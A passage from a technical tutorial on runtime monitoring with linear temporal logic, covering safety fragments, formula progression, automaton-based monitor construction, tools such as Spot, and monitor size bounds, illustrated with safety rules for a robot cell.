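All of this concerns infinite traces, and the grammars behave differently on finite ones, which some planning tools use. At the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false whatever φ is, because no next step exists. Cimatti and colleagues show that this is enough to smuggle "eventually" into the safety grammar. On finite traces,

F docked = docked R (docked ∨ X true)

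At the last step of a finite trace, X true is false, so the robot must have docked by then. On infinite traces, X true always holds, so the right-hand side restricts nothing. Copying the formula from a finite-trace tool into an infinite-trace one therefore removes this requirement without warning.

The remedy is to replace X with a weak next, which counts as true at the last step. The grammar then defines exactly the safety properties of finite traces that LTL can express. *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) proved that if a finite trace satisfies one of these formulas, so does its first step alone. A planner that is allowed to choose when to stop can therefore meet any list of "never" rules by stopping after one step, unless the list is contradictory from the outset.

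### Formulas outside the grammar

A program can check in one pass whether a formula fits the Safety-LTL grammar, which depends on how the formula is written. A formula that doesn't fit the grammar can still express a safety property, because that depends only on which traces satisfy it. This happens even with ordinary requirements such as R2. The definition of weak until gives R2 as (¬move U scan) ∨ G ¬move, which is outside Safety-LTL because it contains an until, but it is equivalent to scan R (¬move ∨ scan), which is in Safety-LTL.

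If a hazard list contains both R4 and R5, their conjunction is outside the grammar because R5 is. But R4 implies R5, so the conjunction is equivalent to R4 and is still a safety property.

Kupferman and Vardi give a more contrived example, [G(q ∨ GF p) ∧ G(r ∨ GF ¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r. As printed, it isn't a safety property, because p can be true infinitely often and false infinitely often on the same trace. It becomes one if GF is replaced with FG. FG p means that p is eventually true forever, and FG ¬p that it is eventually false forever. These cannot both hold, so the formula reduces to G q ∨ G r.

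Sistla proved in 1994 that deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety property is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the complete problems are the hardest in it. Known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. Kupferman and Vardi describe a procedure, essentially Sistla's, for a formula φ:

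1. Build a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for φ. Unlike a deterministic one, it may have several possible next states, and one accepting path is enough for it to accept a trace.
2. Delete every state from which the automaton accepts nothing, and make all the remaining states accepting.
3. Turn the result into a system whose runs are the traces it accepts.
4. Have a model checker, a program that tests whether all runs of a system satisfy a formula, check φ on that system.

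Step 2 produces an automaton for the safety closure of φ. If the new automaton accepts a trace, then after every prefix it is in a state from which the old one accepts some continuation, so no prefix is bad. Conversely, if no prefix is bad, each prefix has a path through the surviving states. Because there are finitely many states, some infinite path follows the whole trace, so the new automaton accepts it. A safety property equals its closure, so step 4 only has to test whether every trace in the closure satisfies φ.

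For ¬move U scan, step 2 turns the strong until into the weak one, as before. The model checker then finds that ∅ ∅ ∅ … violates the original formula, so the answer is no. For (¬move U scan) ∨ G ¬move, the automaton accepted a run that waits forever even before step 2, so the check succeeds.

The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but the procedure can generate states as it needs them, which keeps the memory polynomial. No essentially easier method exists, because a test for safety could also decide whether any LTL formula φ is satisfiable, which is itself a PSPACE-complete problem. The test would be applied to φ ∧ F q, where q is a proposition that does not occur in φ. If no trace satisfies φ, then φ ∧ F q is false everywhere and trivially a safety property. If some trace satisfies φ, it still does so after q is removed from all its steps. The resulting trace violates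 φ ∧ F q but has no bad prefix, since q could still occur after any prefix, so φ ∧ F q is not a safety property.

In practice it makes sense to check the grammar first and run the expensive test only on formulas that fail it.

### What the fragments cost, and how long their formulas get

One might expect the fragments to be easier to work with than full LTL. Artale and colleagues examined two questions that an engineer could ask about a list of requirements. Satisfiability asks whether any trace meets them all. Realizability asks whether a controller can meet them whatever its environment does. In the robot cell, the controller would choose *move* and *stop*, and the environment would choose *door*, *alarm* and *scan*. On infinite traces the answers are:

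| Formulas | Satisfiability | Realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Full LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Safety-LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| G α, with α about the past | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Only X and G | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME allows a running time exponential in a polynomial of the formula's length, and 2EXPTIME adds a second exponential. In the worst case, Safety-LTL is no easier than full LTL on either question. Realizability takes one fewer exponential for the past form, even though it defines the same properties as Safety-LTL. R1 and R4, which need only X and G, are in a lower-complexity class as written.

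It follows that no polynomial-time program can translate Safety-LTL into the past form, because such a program would make 2EXPTIME-complete problems solvable in exponential time. Yet past formulas can be exponentially shorter than their Safety-LTL equivalents, as Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2025) prove in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*. One example is a rule for a machine with n switches and a guard: at every step, the switches are all in their initial positions exactly when the guard is in its initial position. A past formula can refer directly to the first step, as the only one with no step before it, and its length grows in proportion to n. Markey had already shown that a formula with only future operators needs length exponential in n.

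It is an open question whether Safety-LTL can also be exponentially shorter than the past form. Artale and colleagues conjecture that the gap in this direction can be as large as n!. Their candidate for showing this, on the co-safety side, is F((p₁ U q₁) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ U qₙ)), which requires a step from which each qᵢ eventually holds, with pᵢ true until then. Seen from the end, the q's may have occurred in any order, and the only known way to write this with past operators is to list all n! orders (3,628,800 for n = 10).

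*Succinctness of Cosafety Fragments of LTL via Combinatorial Proof Systems (extended version)* (2024) has already shown that, without two-place operators such as until and since, some co-safety properties have future formulas that grow linearly but past formulas that grow exponentially. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) finds that formulas in a past-based language as expressive as full LTL can be exponentially longer or shorter than their LTL equivalents, depending on the property. It also finds that building a controller from the past-based language takes exponentially less computation than from LTL in the worst case.

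## Building the monitor from the formula

A monitor for one of these rules is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). It has finitely many states, and from each state every possible step leads to exactly one next state. Each state outputs violated, satisfied or undecided. Two common methods build such an automaton from a formula. The first rewrites the formula after every step of the run and is easy to do by hand. The second first builds automata on infinite traces and derives the monitor from them. The resulting monitor always outputs violated or satisfied at the earliest possible step, however the formula is written.

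### Rewriting the formula after each step

Each step of a run settles part of a requirement, and formula progression computes the remainder as a new formula for later steps. According to *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011), the name comes from research on planning, where a goal may concern the whole course of a plan, not just its last state. Amjad and colleagues compare the method to the Brzozowski derivative, which does the same for regular expressions.

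Let δ(φ, σ) be the remainder of φ after a step at which exactly the propositions in σ are true. Kupferman and Vardi give the rules for formulas in negation normal form. The last three rows of this table follow from the definitions of G, F and W.

| Formula | Remainder after the step σ |
|---|---|
| p | true if p is in σ, otherwise false |
| ¬p | false if p is in σ, otherwise true |
| φ ∧ ψ | δ(φ, σ) ∧ δ(ψ, σ) |
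| φ ∨ ψ | δ(φ, σ) ∨ δ(ψ, σ) |
| X φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | δ(ψ, σ) ∨ (δ(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| φ R ψ | δ(ψ, σ) ∧ (δ(φ, σ) ∨ (φ R ψ)) |
| G φ | δ(φ, σ) ∧ G φ |
| F φ | δ(φ, σ) ∨ F φ |
| φ W ψ | δ(ψ, σ) ∨ (δ(φ, σ) ∧ (φ W ψ)) |

The constants true and false never change. Under the rule for until, φ U ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. φ R ψ holds now if ψ holds now and either φ also holds now or φ R ψ holds at the next step.

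*From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) states a fact that helps turn these rules into a monitor. If ψ is the remainder of φ after a finite trace u, then for any continuation w, uw satisfies φ exactly when w satisfies ψ. So u is a good prefix if ψ is true, because every continuation then satisfies φ, and a bad prefix if ψ is false, because none does.

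Second, every remainder combines parts of the original formula using "and" and "or". A formula has finitely many parts, so there are finitely many combinations if we count those that are equivalent in propositional logic as the same. We can therefore build a finite automaton with one state for each remainder.

### R1 and R2

In the safety grammar, R2 is scan R (¬move ∨ scan). The rule for release gives

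δ(R2, σ) = (δ(¬move, σ) ∨ δ(scan, σ)) ∧ (δ(scan, σ) ∨ R2)

There are three cases:

- If a scan completes at this step, both brackets are true, so the remainder is true.
- If no scan completes and the robot moves, the first bracket is false, so the remainder is false.
- If no scan completes and the robot stays still, the first bracket is true and the second is R2, so the remainder is R2.

The remainder of R2 is thus always true, false or R2 itself, and three states are enough.

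| State of R2 | Remainder | Scan | No scan, robot moves | No scan, robot still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (undecided) | R2 | satisfied | violated | waiting |
| satisfied | true | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| violated | false | violated | violated | violated |

The monitor for R1 has no "satisfied" state because a later step can always break R1. The remainder of R1 is R1 itself after a harmless step, and false after a step at which the robot moves with the door open.

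| State of R1 | Remainder | Robot moves with the door open | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| unbroken (undecided) | R1 | violated | unbroken |
| violated | false | violated | violated |

### R3, with a run

R3 is G(door → (¬move W scan)), and the formula inside it is R2, so R3 = G(¬door ∨ R2). Its remainder after a step is

δ(R3, σ) = (δ(¬door, σ) ∨ δ(R2, σ)) ∧ R3

If the door is shut, the bracket is true and the remainder is R3. If the door is open, the result depends on R2. If the robot scans at that step, the remainder is R3. If it moves without scanning, the remainder is false. If it does neither, the remainder is R2 ∧ R3, so the robot must scan before it may move.

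Progressing R2 ∧ R3 produces nothing new. A scan brings it back to R3, a movement without a scan makes it false, and otherwise it stays R2 ∧ R3. If the door is still open, the rules add a second copy of R2, but R2 ∧ R2 is just R2. The monitor has three states:

| State of R3 | Remainder | Scan | No scan, door open, moves | No scan, door open, still | No scan, door shut, moves | No scan, door shut, still |
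|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | R3 | free | violated | scan owed | free | free |
| scan owed | R2 ∧ R3 | free | violated | scan owed | violated | scan owed |
| violated | false | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The states "free" and "scan owed" are both undecided. They differ only in what happens when the robot moves with the door shut, so the monitor only has to store whether a scan is owed, which takes one bit.

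Here is a run of eight steps through the table, starting in the state "free":

| Step | True at this step | State afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {move} | free | The door has not been open yet |
| 1 | {door} | scan owed | The door opens without a scan |
| 2 | {door, scan} | free | The scan counts for this step |
| 3 | {door} | scan owed | The door is still open, so the wait starts again |
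| 4 | ∅ | scan owed | Shutting the door does not replace a scan |
| 5 | {scan} | free | A scan completes with the door shut |
| 6 | {move} | free | The robot may move |
| 7 | {door, move} | violated | The robot moves with the door open and no scan |

If the robot had moved at step 4, it would have violated R3 there, although the door was shut.

### R4 and the oldest alarm

R4 requires a stop within three steps of every alarm. If an alarm goes off and no stop comes at the same step, the remainder is

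R4 ∧ (stop ∨ X stop ∨ X X stop)

The controller now has three steps left to stop the robot. Each step without a stop removes the last alternative from the bracket, until only "stop" is left. If the next step has no stop either, the remainder becomes false.

If a second alarm goes off one step after the first, again without a stop, the first alarm leaves stop ∨ X stop and the second adds stop ∨ X stop ∨ X X stop. Anything that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, so we can drop the second. One stop satisfies the requirement for every open alarm, so only the oldest alarm's deadline matters.

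| State of R4 | Stop | No stop, alarm | No stop, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no alarm open | no alarm open | 3 steps left | no alarm open |
| 3 steps left | no alarm open | 2 steps left | 2 steps left |
| 2 steps left | no alarm open | 1 step left | 1 step left |
| 1 step left | no alarm open | violated | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

This makes five states. For a deadline of k steps, the monitor has k + 2 states: one for each number of steps left from 1 to k, one for "no alarm open" and one for "violated". If each alarm needed its own stop, the monitor would also have to track the younger alarms and would need more states.

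### What the rewriting can miss

We could drop the younger deadline because one formula implies another. Propositional logic is enough to show this when R4 is written out in full. But if R4 is in its nested form, stop ∨ X(stop ∨ X(stop ∨ X stop)), a program that treats every X-formula as an opaque symbol can't derive that X stop implies X(stop ∨ X stop), so it would build six states where five are enough.

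An extra state does no harm, but a similar weakness can delay a verdict or prevent it altogether. Recall the two rules that the robot must reach its dock at some point and must not dock after an alarm. After an alarm, the remainder of their conjunction is

F docked ∧ G ¬docked ∧ G(alarm → G ¬docked)

No trace satisfies the remainder, F docked ∧ G ¬docked, so the prefix is bad. But propositional logic treats the two conjuncts as unrelated statements, so it cannot reduce the remainder to false. If the robot then never docks, as the second rule requires, the remainder stays the same and the monitor never reports anything.

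Amjad and colleagues proved that progression recognises every good and bad prefix if the program that simplifies remainders reduces every valid formula to true and every unsatisfiable formula to false. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, so testing for such formulas at every step of a robot's control loop would be impractical. But there are only finitely many remainders, so a program can test each of them before the run starts.

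Propositional simplification eventually detects every violation of a Safety-LTL formula, because the progression rules evaluate the same finite stretches of the trace as the proof that these formulas are safety properties. However, it may detect the violation late. For example, no trace satisfies G stop ∧ X ¬stop, so a perfect monitor reports a violation before the first step. With propositional simplification alone, if stop holds at the first step, the remaining formula is G stop ∧ ¬stop, which becomes false only after the second step. This delay does not occur for any of R1 to R4.

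### The general construction

Bauer and colleagues avoid the dependence on how the formula is written. Their construction takes any LTL formula φ and has six stages:

1. Write down φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Build a nondeterministic Büchi automaton for each.
3. For every state of both automata, test whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace from there.
4. Treat both automata as automata on finite traces, and let exactly the states that passed the test be accepting.
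5. Make both deterministic with the subset construction. Each new state is a set of old ones, namely all the states that the old automaton could be in after the steps so far.
6. Run the two side by side as a single automaton, called their product, assign the outputs, and merge states that no future input can tell apart.

The monitor outputs "violated" if the automaton for φ rejects the steps so far, "satisfied" if the automaton for ¬φ rejects them, and "undecided" if both accept. The two automata cannot both reject, because every infinite continuation satisfies either φ or ¬φ.

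Starting from both the formula and its negation avoids complementing a Büchi automaton, which is hard, whereas negating a formula takes one symbol. The test in stage 3 replaces the Büchi condition, which can't be checked on a finite run, with a check for whether some acceptable future exists from the current state. This takes linear time, since it only checks whether the state can reach a cycle that contains an accepting state. The subset construction removes nondeterminism by following all possible paths at once. Minimisation merges states whose differences can't affect a later output.

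This monitor reports as early as possible. Let u be the finite trace so far. The automaton for φ accepts u if and only if u can lead it to a state from which it accepts some infinite trace w, in which case uw satisfies φ. So it rejects u exactly when no continuation of u satisfies φ, which is the definition of a bad prefix. The monitor therefore outputs "violated" on every bad prefix, including the minimal one, and on no other prefix. The same argument with ¬φ covers good prefixes.

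Bauer and colleagues stop after stage 4 in their own software. During the run, the monitor keeps the current set of states for each automaton and updates both sets at every step, so it computes only the sets that the run reaches. They do the emptiness test beforehand because repeating it during the run would take too much computation.

### The example ¬spawn U init

Bauer and colleagues demonstrate the construction on a C++ program that must finish initializing before it starts any threads, a requirement written as ¬spawn U init. C++ does not fix the order in which static objects in different parts of a program are created, so a thread that starts too early may need a lock that doesn't exist yet.

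The automaton for the formula has two states. In "waiting", it can stay on any step without a spawn or move to "done" on any step with an init. From "done", it accepts everything. The automaton for the negation also starts in "waiting", where it can stay on any step without an init or move to "broken" on a step with a spawn and no init. From "broken", it accepts everything. All four states pass the emptiness test.

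The paper calls these automata deterministic already, but the labels it prints on the edges overlap. A step at which only init is true satisfies both "no spawn" and "init", so the first automaton may either stay in "waiting" or move to "done". The subset construction therefore has real work to do, and the product has five reachable states:

| Automaton for the formula | Automaton for the negation | Output | What has happened |
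|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | undecided | Neither event yet |
| no state left | waiting or broken | violated | A spawn came first, and no init has followed |
| no state left | broken | violated | A spawn came first, and an init followed |
| waiting or done | no state left | satisfied | An init came first, and no spawn has occurred |
| done | no state left | satisfied | An init came first, with a spawn at that step or later |

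Minimisation merges the two violated states, since both remain violated forever, and likewise merges the two satisfied states, which leaves three. Bauer and colleagues count four product states, compared with five in this table, but arrive at the same three.

If we replace *spawn* with *move* and *init* with *scan*, these three states and their transitions are those of R2. But the formula here is the strong until and R2 is the weak one. In the Büchi automata, the two formulas differ only in whether waiting forever is acceptable:

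- For the strong until, "waiting" is not an accepting state in the automaton for the formula, and it is one in the automaton for the negation.
- For the weak until, it is the other way round.

Stage 3 removes this difference. From "waiting", each automaton can reach a state in which it accepts everything, so "waiting" passes the test whether or not it was accepting before. The automata for the weak and strong formulas are therefore identical from stage 4 onwards, and so are the monitors. Progression leads to the same conclusion, because its rules for U and W are the same except for the operator's letter.

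### Why R5 ends up with one state

R5 is G(¬alarm ∨ F stop). Progression gives two remainders, R5 itself and R5 ∧ F stop. The second appears when an alarm goes off without a stop and lasts until a stop comes.

| State of R5 | Remainder | Stop | No stop, alarm | No stop, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no alarm open | R5 | no alarm open | alarm open | no alarm open |
| alarm open | R5 ∧ F stop | no alarm open | alarm open | alarm open |

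The table contains neither "satisfied" nor "violated", so both states are undecided and the monitor can never leave them. Minimisation merges states whose outputs never differ, which leaves a single undecided state with a loop for every possible step:

| State of R5 after minimisation | Any step |
|---|---|
| undecided | undecided |

The general construction arrives at the same place. R5 has no bad or good prefixes, so neither automaton ever rejects.

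In the mailing-list thread *SPOT translation produces unexpected results*, a student, Lemieux (2014), asked why the tool Spot had turned G(a → F b), which is R5 with different proposition names, into a monitor that accepted everything. Alexandre Duret-Lutz, who develops Spot, replied that no finite prefix can invalidate the formula, and that she might want a logic on finite traces. She was analysing logs, and no further event can follow a complete log. An automaton for complete logs keeps both states of R5 and accepts a log if it is in the state "no alarm open" when the log ends. On a running robot it would detect violations poorly, because it would reject the run whenever the controller had not yet answered an alarm.

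### Why the subset construction is enough

The subset construction preserves which finite traces an automaton accepts. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a finite trace if at least one path ends in an accepting state. The set of possible current states is enough to check this, so the construction doesn't need to record how each path got there.

For infinite traces, the history of each path does matter. The formula FG ¬door, for example, requires the door to stay shut from some step on. A Büchi automaton for it starts in a state "searching", where it can remain on any step. On any step with the door shut, it can also guess that the door will never open again and move to the accepting state "committed", where it can stay only while the door is shut.

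Suppose the door is open at every even-numbered step and shut at every odd-numbered one. This trace violates the formula. At each odd step, a new path moves to "committed", and at the next step the door opens and that path ends. The automaton produced by the subset construction reaches the set {searching, committed} infinitely often, and this set contains an accepting state. If we kept the Büchi condition, this automaton would accept the trace, because its states don't record whether one path stays in "committed" or infinitely many paths each visit it briefly.

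No choice of accepting sets fixes this, because no deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG ¬door. General LTL formulas therefore need a stronger kind of deterministic automaton. *LTL to Deterministic Emerson-Lei Automata* (Müller and Sickert, 2017) describes Safra's construction as the best-known method. It turns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton into a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition can also require that certain states occur only finitely often. Verification of probabilistic systems often needs such automata, but monitoring doesn't because a monitor only has to recognise bad and good prefixes, which are finite. Kupferman and Vardi point out that their construction for bad prefixes avoids Safra's method and uses only subsets.

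An infinite trace satisfies a safety property exactly when the property's monitor never enters "violated". Müller and Sickert's tool Delag uses this to translate LTL into deterministic automata. It splits a formula into parts and applies progression directly to the parts in Safety-LTL or coSafety-LTL, without first building a nondeterministic automaton. For formulas outside the fragments it supports, Delag relies on other translators.

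### Tools

Spot is an open-source library for C++ and Python with a set of command-line programs. Duret-Lutz (2026), in *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot*, calls it mature and recommends it for teaching as well as research. Its developers still maintain it: Spot (2026) announced version 2.16 on 3 September 2026. This command builds a deterministic monitor for R3:

`ltl2tgba -M -D 'G(door -> (!move W scan))'`

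According to *Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, Spot builds a generalized Büchi automaton for the formula φ, deletes the parts that cannot reach an accepting cycle, drops the acceptance condition, applies the subset construction and minimises the result. This is the half of the general construction that starts from φ, so the monitor detects violations of φ but not satisfaction. To detect satisfaction as well, an engineer can run a second monitor, built for ¬φ, alongside the first, because a run that violates ¬φ satisfies φ.

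A monitor from Spot has no "violated" state. It detects an error when the current state has no transition for the step that just occurred, so the program around it has to treat a missing transition as a violation. The documentation's example is G(press → red U green), which requires the red light to stay on after a button press until the green one comes on. The printed monitor has two states, and if we read *press* as *door*, *red* as ¬*move* and *green* as *scan*, they are "free" and "scan owed" from the table for R3. According to the documentation, the monitor represents the formula's safety closure, which has a weak until in place of the formula's strong until. Running `ltlfilt --safety` on a formula first shows whether the monitor will lose anything in this way.

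Spot has a short notation for deadlines, so R4 becomes `G(alarm -> F[0..3] stop)`. Before version 2.16, the bounds in such operators could not exceed 254, which limited deadlines to 25.4 seconds in a controller that takes a step every 100 milliseconds. Version 2.16 raised the limit to 65,534, or about 109 minutes at the same rate.

LTL3 Tools implement the full construction of Bauer and colleagues. The command `ltl2mon "(! spawn) U init"` draws the three-state monitor, with violated in red, satisfied in green and undecided in yellow. The copyright notice on the project's page ends in 2018, and its prebuilt binaries run only on 32-bit Linux. Owl, another library that translates LTL into automata, has a latest listed release from October 2021. Spot is the safer choice for a new project, even though it takes two monitors to get all three verdicts.

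## How large the monitors become

The monitors for R1 to R4 have two to five states, but some formulas that fit on a page need more states than any computer could store. Such formulas are rare among the published specifications that researchers have measured. For a hazard list, the monitor's size depends mostly on how the rules are combined.

### The worst case

Kupferman and Vardi proved that an automaton for all the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length n can need doubly exponentially many states. The upper bound is 2^(2^O(n)), because the Büchi automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula and the subset construction can add a second exponential. Their lower bound is 2^(2^Ω(√n)), so no construction can avoid the second exponential.

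The proof of the lower bound uses sequences of binary words, which we can read as a rule about single-use codes. A machine logs n-bit codes until the first request arrives, and that request must come with an n-bit code that is not yet in the log.

If two runs have logged different sets of codes, at least one code is in one log but not the other. A request with that code would violate the rule in one run but not in the other, so a deterministic monitor must be in different states for the two runs before the request. It therefore needs a separate state for every possible set of codes. There are 2^n n-bit codes and 2^(2^n) sets of them, or 256 sets for three-bit codes and about 4.3 billion for five-bit codes.

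The formula for this rule is short by comparison. It compares two codes bit by bit and uses i nested X's to reach the i-th bit, so its length grows with the square of the number of bits. A formula of length n can therefore handle codes of about √n bits, which is why the lower bound has a square root. Bauer and colleagues quote the bound without the root, but the proof only gives the weaker bound with it.

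### What the measurements found

Bauer and colleagues tested their construction on formulas from a survey by Dwyer and colleagues, who had collected 447 temporal specifications from practice to find common patterns. The survey labels 108 of them as LTL, and 97 of these were complete and syntactically correct. For 43 formulas the monitor had a single undecided state, as for R5. A later passage of the paper gives 44, but *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018) puts the share of unmonitorable formulas in this test at 44%, which fits 43 out of 97. The other 54 monitors had about as many states as their formulas had symbols. Every monitor was smaller than the two Büchi automata it was built from.

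A stored monitor also includes its transitions. The robot cell has six propositions, so each state has 64 transitions, and a full table for R4 would have 320 entries. But R4 mentions only *alarm* and *stop*, so it needs only four entries per state, or 20 in total. In the survey, almost all monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

These results are good evidence that single requirements, as engineers write them, have small monitors, but weaker evidence about hazard lists, because each monitor covered only one formula. Bauer and colleagues attribute the small sizes to the choice of formulas, not to their method.

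### Many rules in one automaton

Invariance requirements are the easiest to combine. The formula G ¬h₁ ∧ G ¬h₂ is equivalent to G ¬(h₁ ∨ h₂), so a single monitor with two states can check any number of them. It reports only that some rule was violated, but the label set at the step where the violation occurs shows which one.

Ordering requirements also merge if they forbid actions until the same event. "No arm movement before the scan" and "no gripper movement before the scan" combine into one rule, that neither part may move before the scan, and its monitor needs three states. When rules form a chain, such as water before catalyst and catalyst before heating, each further rule adds only one state, because the monitor tracks how far along the chain the run has got.

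Independent ordering rules need larger monitors. Suppose there are n rules ¬bᵢ W aᵢ, each with its own two events. Until a rule is broken, each is either waiting for aᵢ or already satisfied, which gives 2^n combinations. Each combination needs its own state, because any two differ on some rule i, and the event bᵢ violates the list only in the one where rule i is still waiting. Adding the violated state gives 2^n + 1 states.

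| n rules of this kind | States as one automaton | Total states as separate monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance requirements | 2 | 2n |
| Orderings that wait for the same event | 3 | 3n |
| Orderings in a chain | n + 2 | 3n |
| Independent orderings | 2^n + 1 | 3n |
| Independent deadlines of k steps | (k + 1)^n + 1 | n(k + 2) |

For 20 independent orderings, a single automaton has 1,048,577 states, while separate monitors have 60 in total. *Determinizing Monitors for HML with Recursion* (2016) describes the same growth for another logic, in which n submonitors can produce exponentially many combinations over a long enough trace. The single automaton needs the extra space for its transition table. Its current state takes about 20 bits, compared with 40 for the separate monitors, which use two bits each.

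A single deadline adds states only linearly, as with the k + 2 states for "a stop within k steps of every alarm". If the stop has to come exactly k steps after every alarm, the growth is exponential. One stop no longer satisfies the requirement for all pending alarms, so the monitor needs 2^k + 1 states to track which of the last k steps had an alarm. For k = 10, that is 1,025 states, compared with 12 for the ordinary deadline.

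For the robot cell, a single automaton for all four rules has nine states, while the separate monitors have 13 in total. After the door has been open without a scan, what remains of R3 is R2 ∧ R3, so the monitor for R2 ∧ R3 is the one for R3, started in the state "scan owed". Adding R1 redirects some transitions to "violated" but adds no states. Combining the two undecided states with R4's four gives eight, and "violated" is the ninth.

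Separate monitors can also miss conflicts between rules, as with the two rules about docking. If all the rules are safety properties, separate monitors still report the violation, but late. Suppose one rule requires the robot to move at the step after an alarm, and another requires it to stay still at that step. An automaton for the conjunction reports a violation at the alarm, one step before separate monitors do.

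A rule with parameters needs a separate copy of its monitor for each combination of values. If a rule applies to each pair of 20 robots and 50 doors, the program has to run 1,000 copies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, attribute the high overhead of this kind of monitoring mainly to the number of copies. They propose deleting a copy once no verdict is possible from its current state. The program can also delete a copy of R2's monitor once its scan has completed, because the verdict is then final.

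### One bit per subformula

A program can avoid the table of states altogether if the requirement has the past form G α. Havelund and Roșu proposed monitors of this kind in 2002. The program stores the truth value of each past subformula at the previous step and computes the new values from the old ones and the current labels:

| Subformula | Value at this step | Value before the first step |
|---|---|---|
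| Y φ | the previous value of φ | φ counts as false |
| φ S ψ | ψ ∨ (φ ∧ previous value of φ S ψ) | false |
| O φ | φ ∨ previous value of O φ | false |
| H φ | φ ∧ previous value of H φ | true |

In the past form, R3 is G(move → ((¬door S scan) ∨ H ¬door)), so two bits are enough. On the run {door} ∅ {move}, the open door at step 0 sets both bits to false. They are still false when the robot moves at step 2, so the program reports a violation.

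The program uses about one bit of memory per subformula, and its time per step is proportional to the formula's length. For the rule about a stop exactly k steps after an alarm, it stores k bits recording whether there was an alarm at each of the last k steps, and these replace the 2^k + 1 states.

The past form can also use more bits than necessary. For R4, it needs six bits to store the alarms and stops of the last three steps, while the automaton's five states fit into three bits. For a deadline 300 steps away, it needs 600 bits, while a counter needs only nine. The verdict can also come late, as with G ¬Y door.

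These results are consistent with the worst-case bound. Bauer and colleagues suggest that approaches such as Havelund and Roșu's may have better bounds because they use a less expressive fragment, a logic in which some properties need longer formulas, or several synchronised automata instead of one, which requires more computation during the run. For past formulas, the reason is that some properties need longer formulas. A monitor that stores one bit for each of m subformulas has at most 2^m states, so a rule that needs 2^(2^n) states, such as the one about codes, needs a past formula with about 2^n subformulas.

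### Tight and fine automata

Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton tight for a safety property if it accepts exactly the bad prefixes. They call it fine if it accepts only bad prefixes and accepts at least one prefix of every violating trace. For R1, an automaton that waits one more step after the robot moves with the door open before accepting is fine but not tight.

The rule about codes shows how the weaker demand can save states. Suppose all 2^n codes are in the log when the request arrives. Any code that follows is a repeat, so the run up to the request is already a bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi show that even a nondeterministic automaton has to track the whole set of codes to accept at that point. A fine automaton can instead accept after reading the code that comes with the request. If it is nondeterministic, it can follow a separate path for each logged code, and each path only has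 to store that code and compare it with the new one, which takes roughly n · 2^n states.

Kupferman and Vardi could build small fine automata for most natural formulas but left the general case open. Kupferman and Lampert solved it in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, showing that every safety formula φ of length n has a nondeterministic fine automaton with 2^O(n) states. They count how often a path through a Büchi automaton for ¬φ visits accepting states. If that automaton has m accepting states and a Büchi automaton for φ has k states, then a finite trace is a bad prefix for φ whenever a path on it makes more than m · k such visits.

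To see why, suppose the trace were not a bad prefix. Then the automaton for φ would also have a path on the trace. With more than m · k visits, some pair of an accepting state of the first automaton and a state of the second occurs twice. Repeating the part of the trace between the two occurrences forever gives an infinite trace. The first automaton accepts it because it keeps returning to the accepting state. The second accepts it too, because an automaton without useless states for a safety property accepts every trace on which it has an infinite path. So the trace would satisfy both φ and ¬φ, which is impossible.

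The fine automaton consists of m · k + 1 copies of the automaton for ¬φ, and each visit to an accepting state moves the path to the next copy. For R1, m and k are both 1, so the automaton accepts only on the second visit, one step late.

These savings matter mainly for model checking, which happens before the system runs, so late detection does no harm. In the example of the codes, the weaker requirement doesn't make a DFA any smaller. A DFA can't follow several paths, so its state must record the whole log to check the code that comes with the request. This takes 2^(2^n) states whether the DFA is tight or only fine. Bauer and colleagues' software stores the nondeterministic automaton's set of current states, which takes one bit per state and can still be exponential in the formula's length.

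### Informative prefixes

Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if it contains everything needed to see the violation from the formula itself. To test a prefix, we put the negation of the formula into negation normal form and, at each step, keep a list of what remains to be shown. A proposition on the list has to be true at that step. A formula X ψ puts ψ on the list for the next step, and an until that isn't yet fulfilled stays on the list. The prefix is informative if we can empty the list by the end of the prefix. The test takes time proportional to the length of the prefix times the length of the formula.

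The negation of R1 is F(move ∧ door). On the run {move} {move, door}, the list at step 0 contains this formula, which we carry over to step 1. Both propositions are true at step 1, so no formula remains to carry over and the prefix is informative.

On this basis, Kupferman and Vardi divide safety formulas into three classes. The examples below come from Bauer and colleagues:

| Class | Definition | Example | Informative prefix after p first fails |
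|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally safe | Every bad prefix is informative | G p | at the same step |
| Accidentally safe | Every violating trace has an informative prefix, but some bad prefixes are not informative | G(p ∨ X false) | one step later |
| Pathologically safe | Some violating trace has no informative prefix | G(p ∨ F false) | never |

All three formulas are true of the same traces. In the second, the negation contains X true, so the list keeps an entry for the next step even though that entry must hold. In the third, the negation contains G true, which stays on the list forever.

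R1 to R4 are intentionally safe. Kupferman and Vardi proved that no formula in the Safety-LTL grammar is pathologically safe. A monitor that looks only for informative prefixes of such a formula may therefore raise its alarm late, as with progression, but it will raise one for every violation. Deciding whether a safety formula outside this grammar is pathologically safe is PSPACE-complete.

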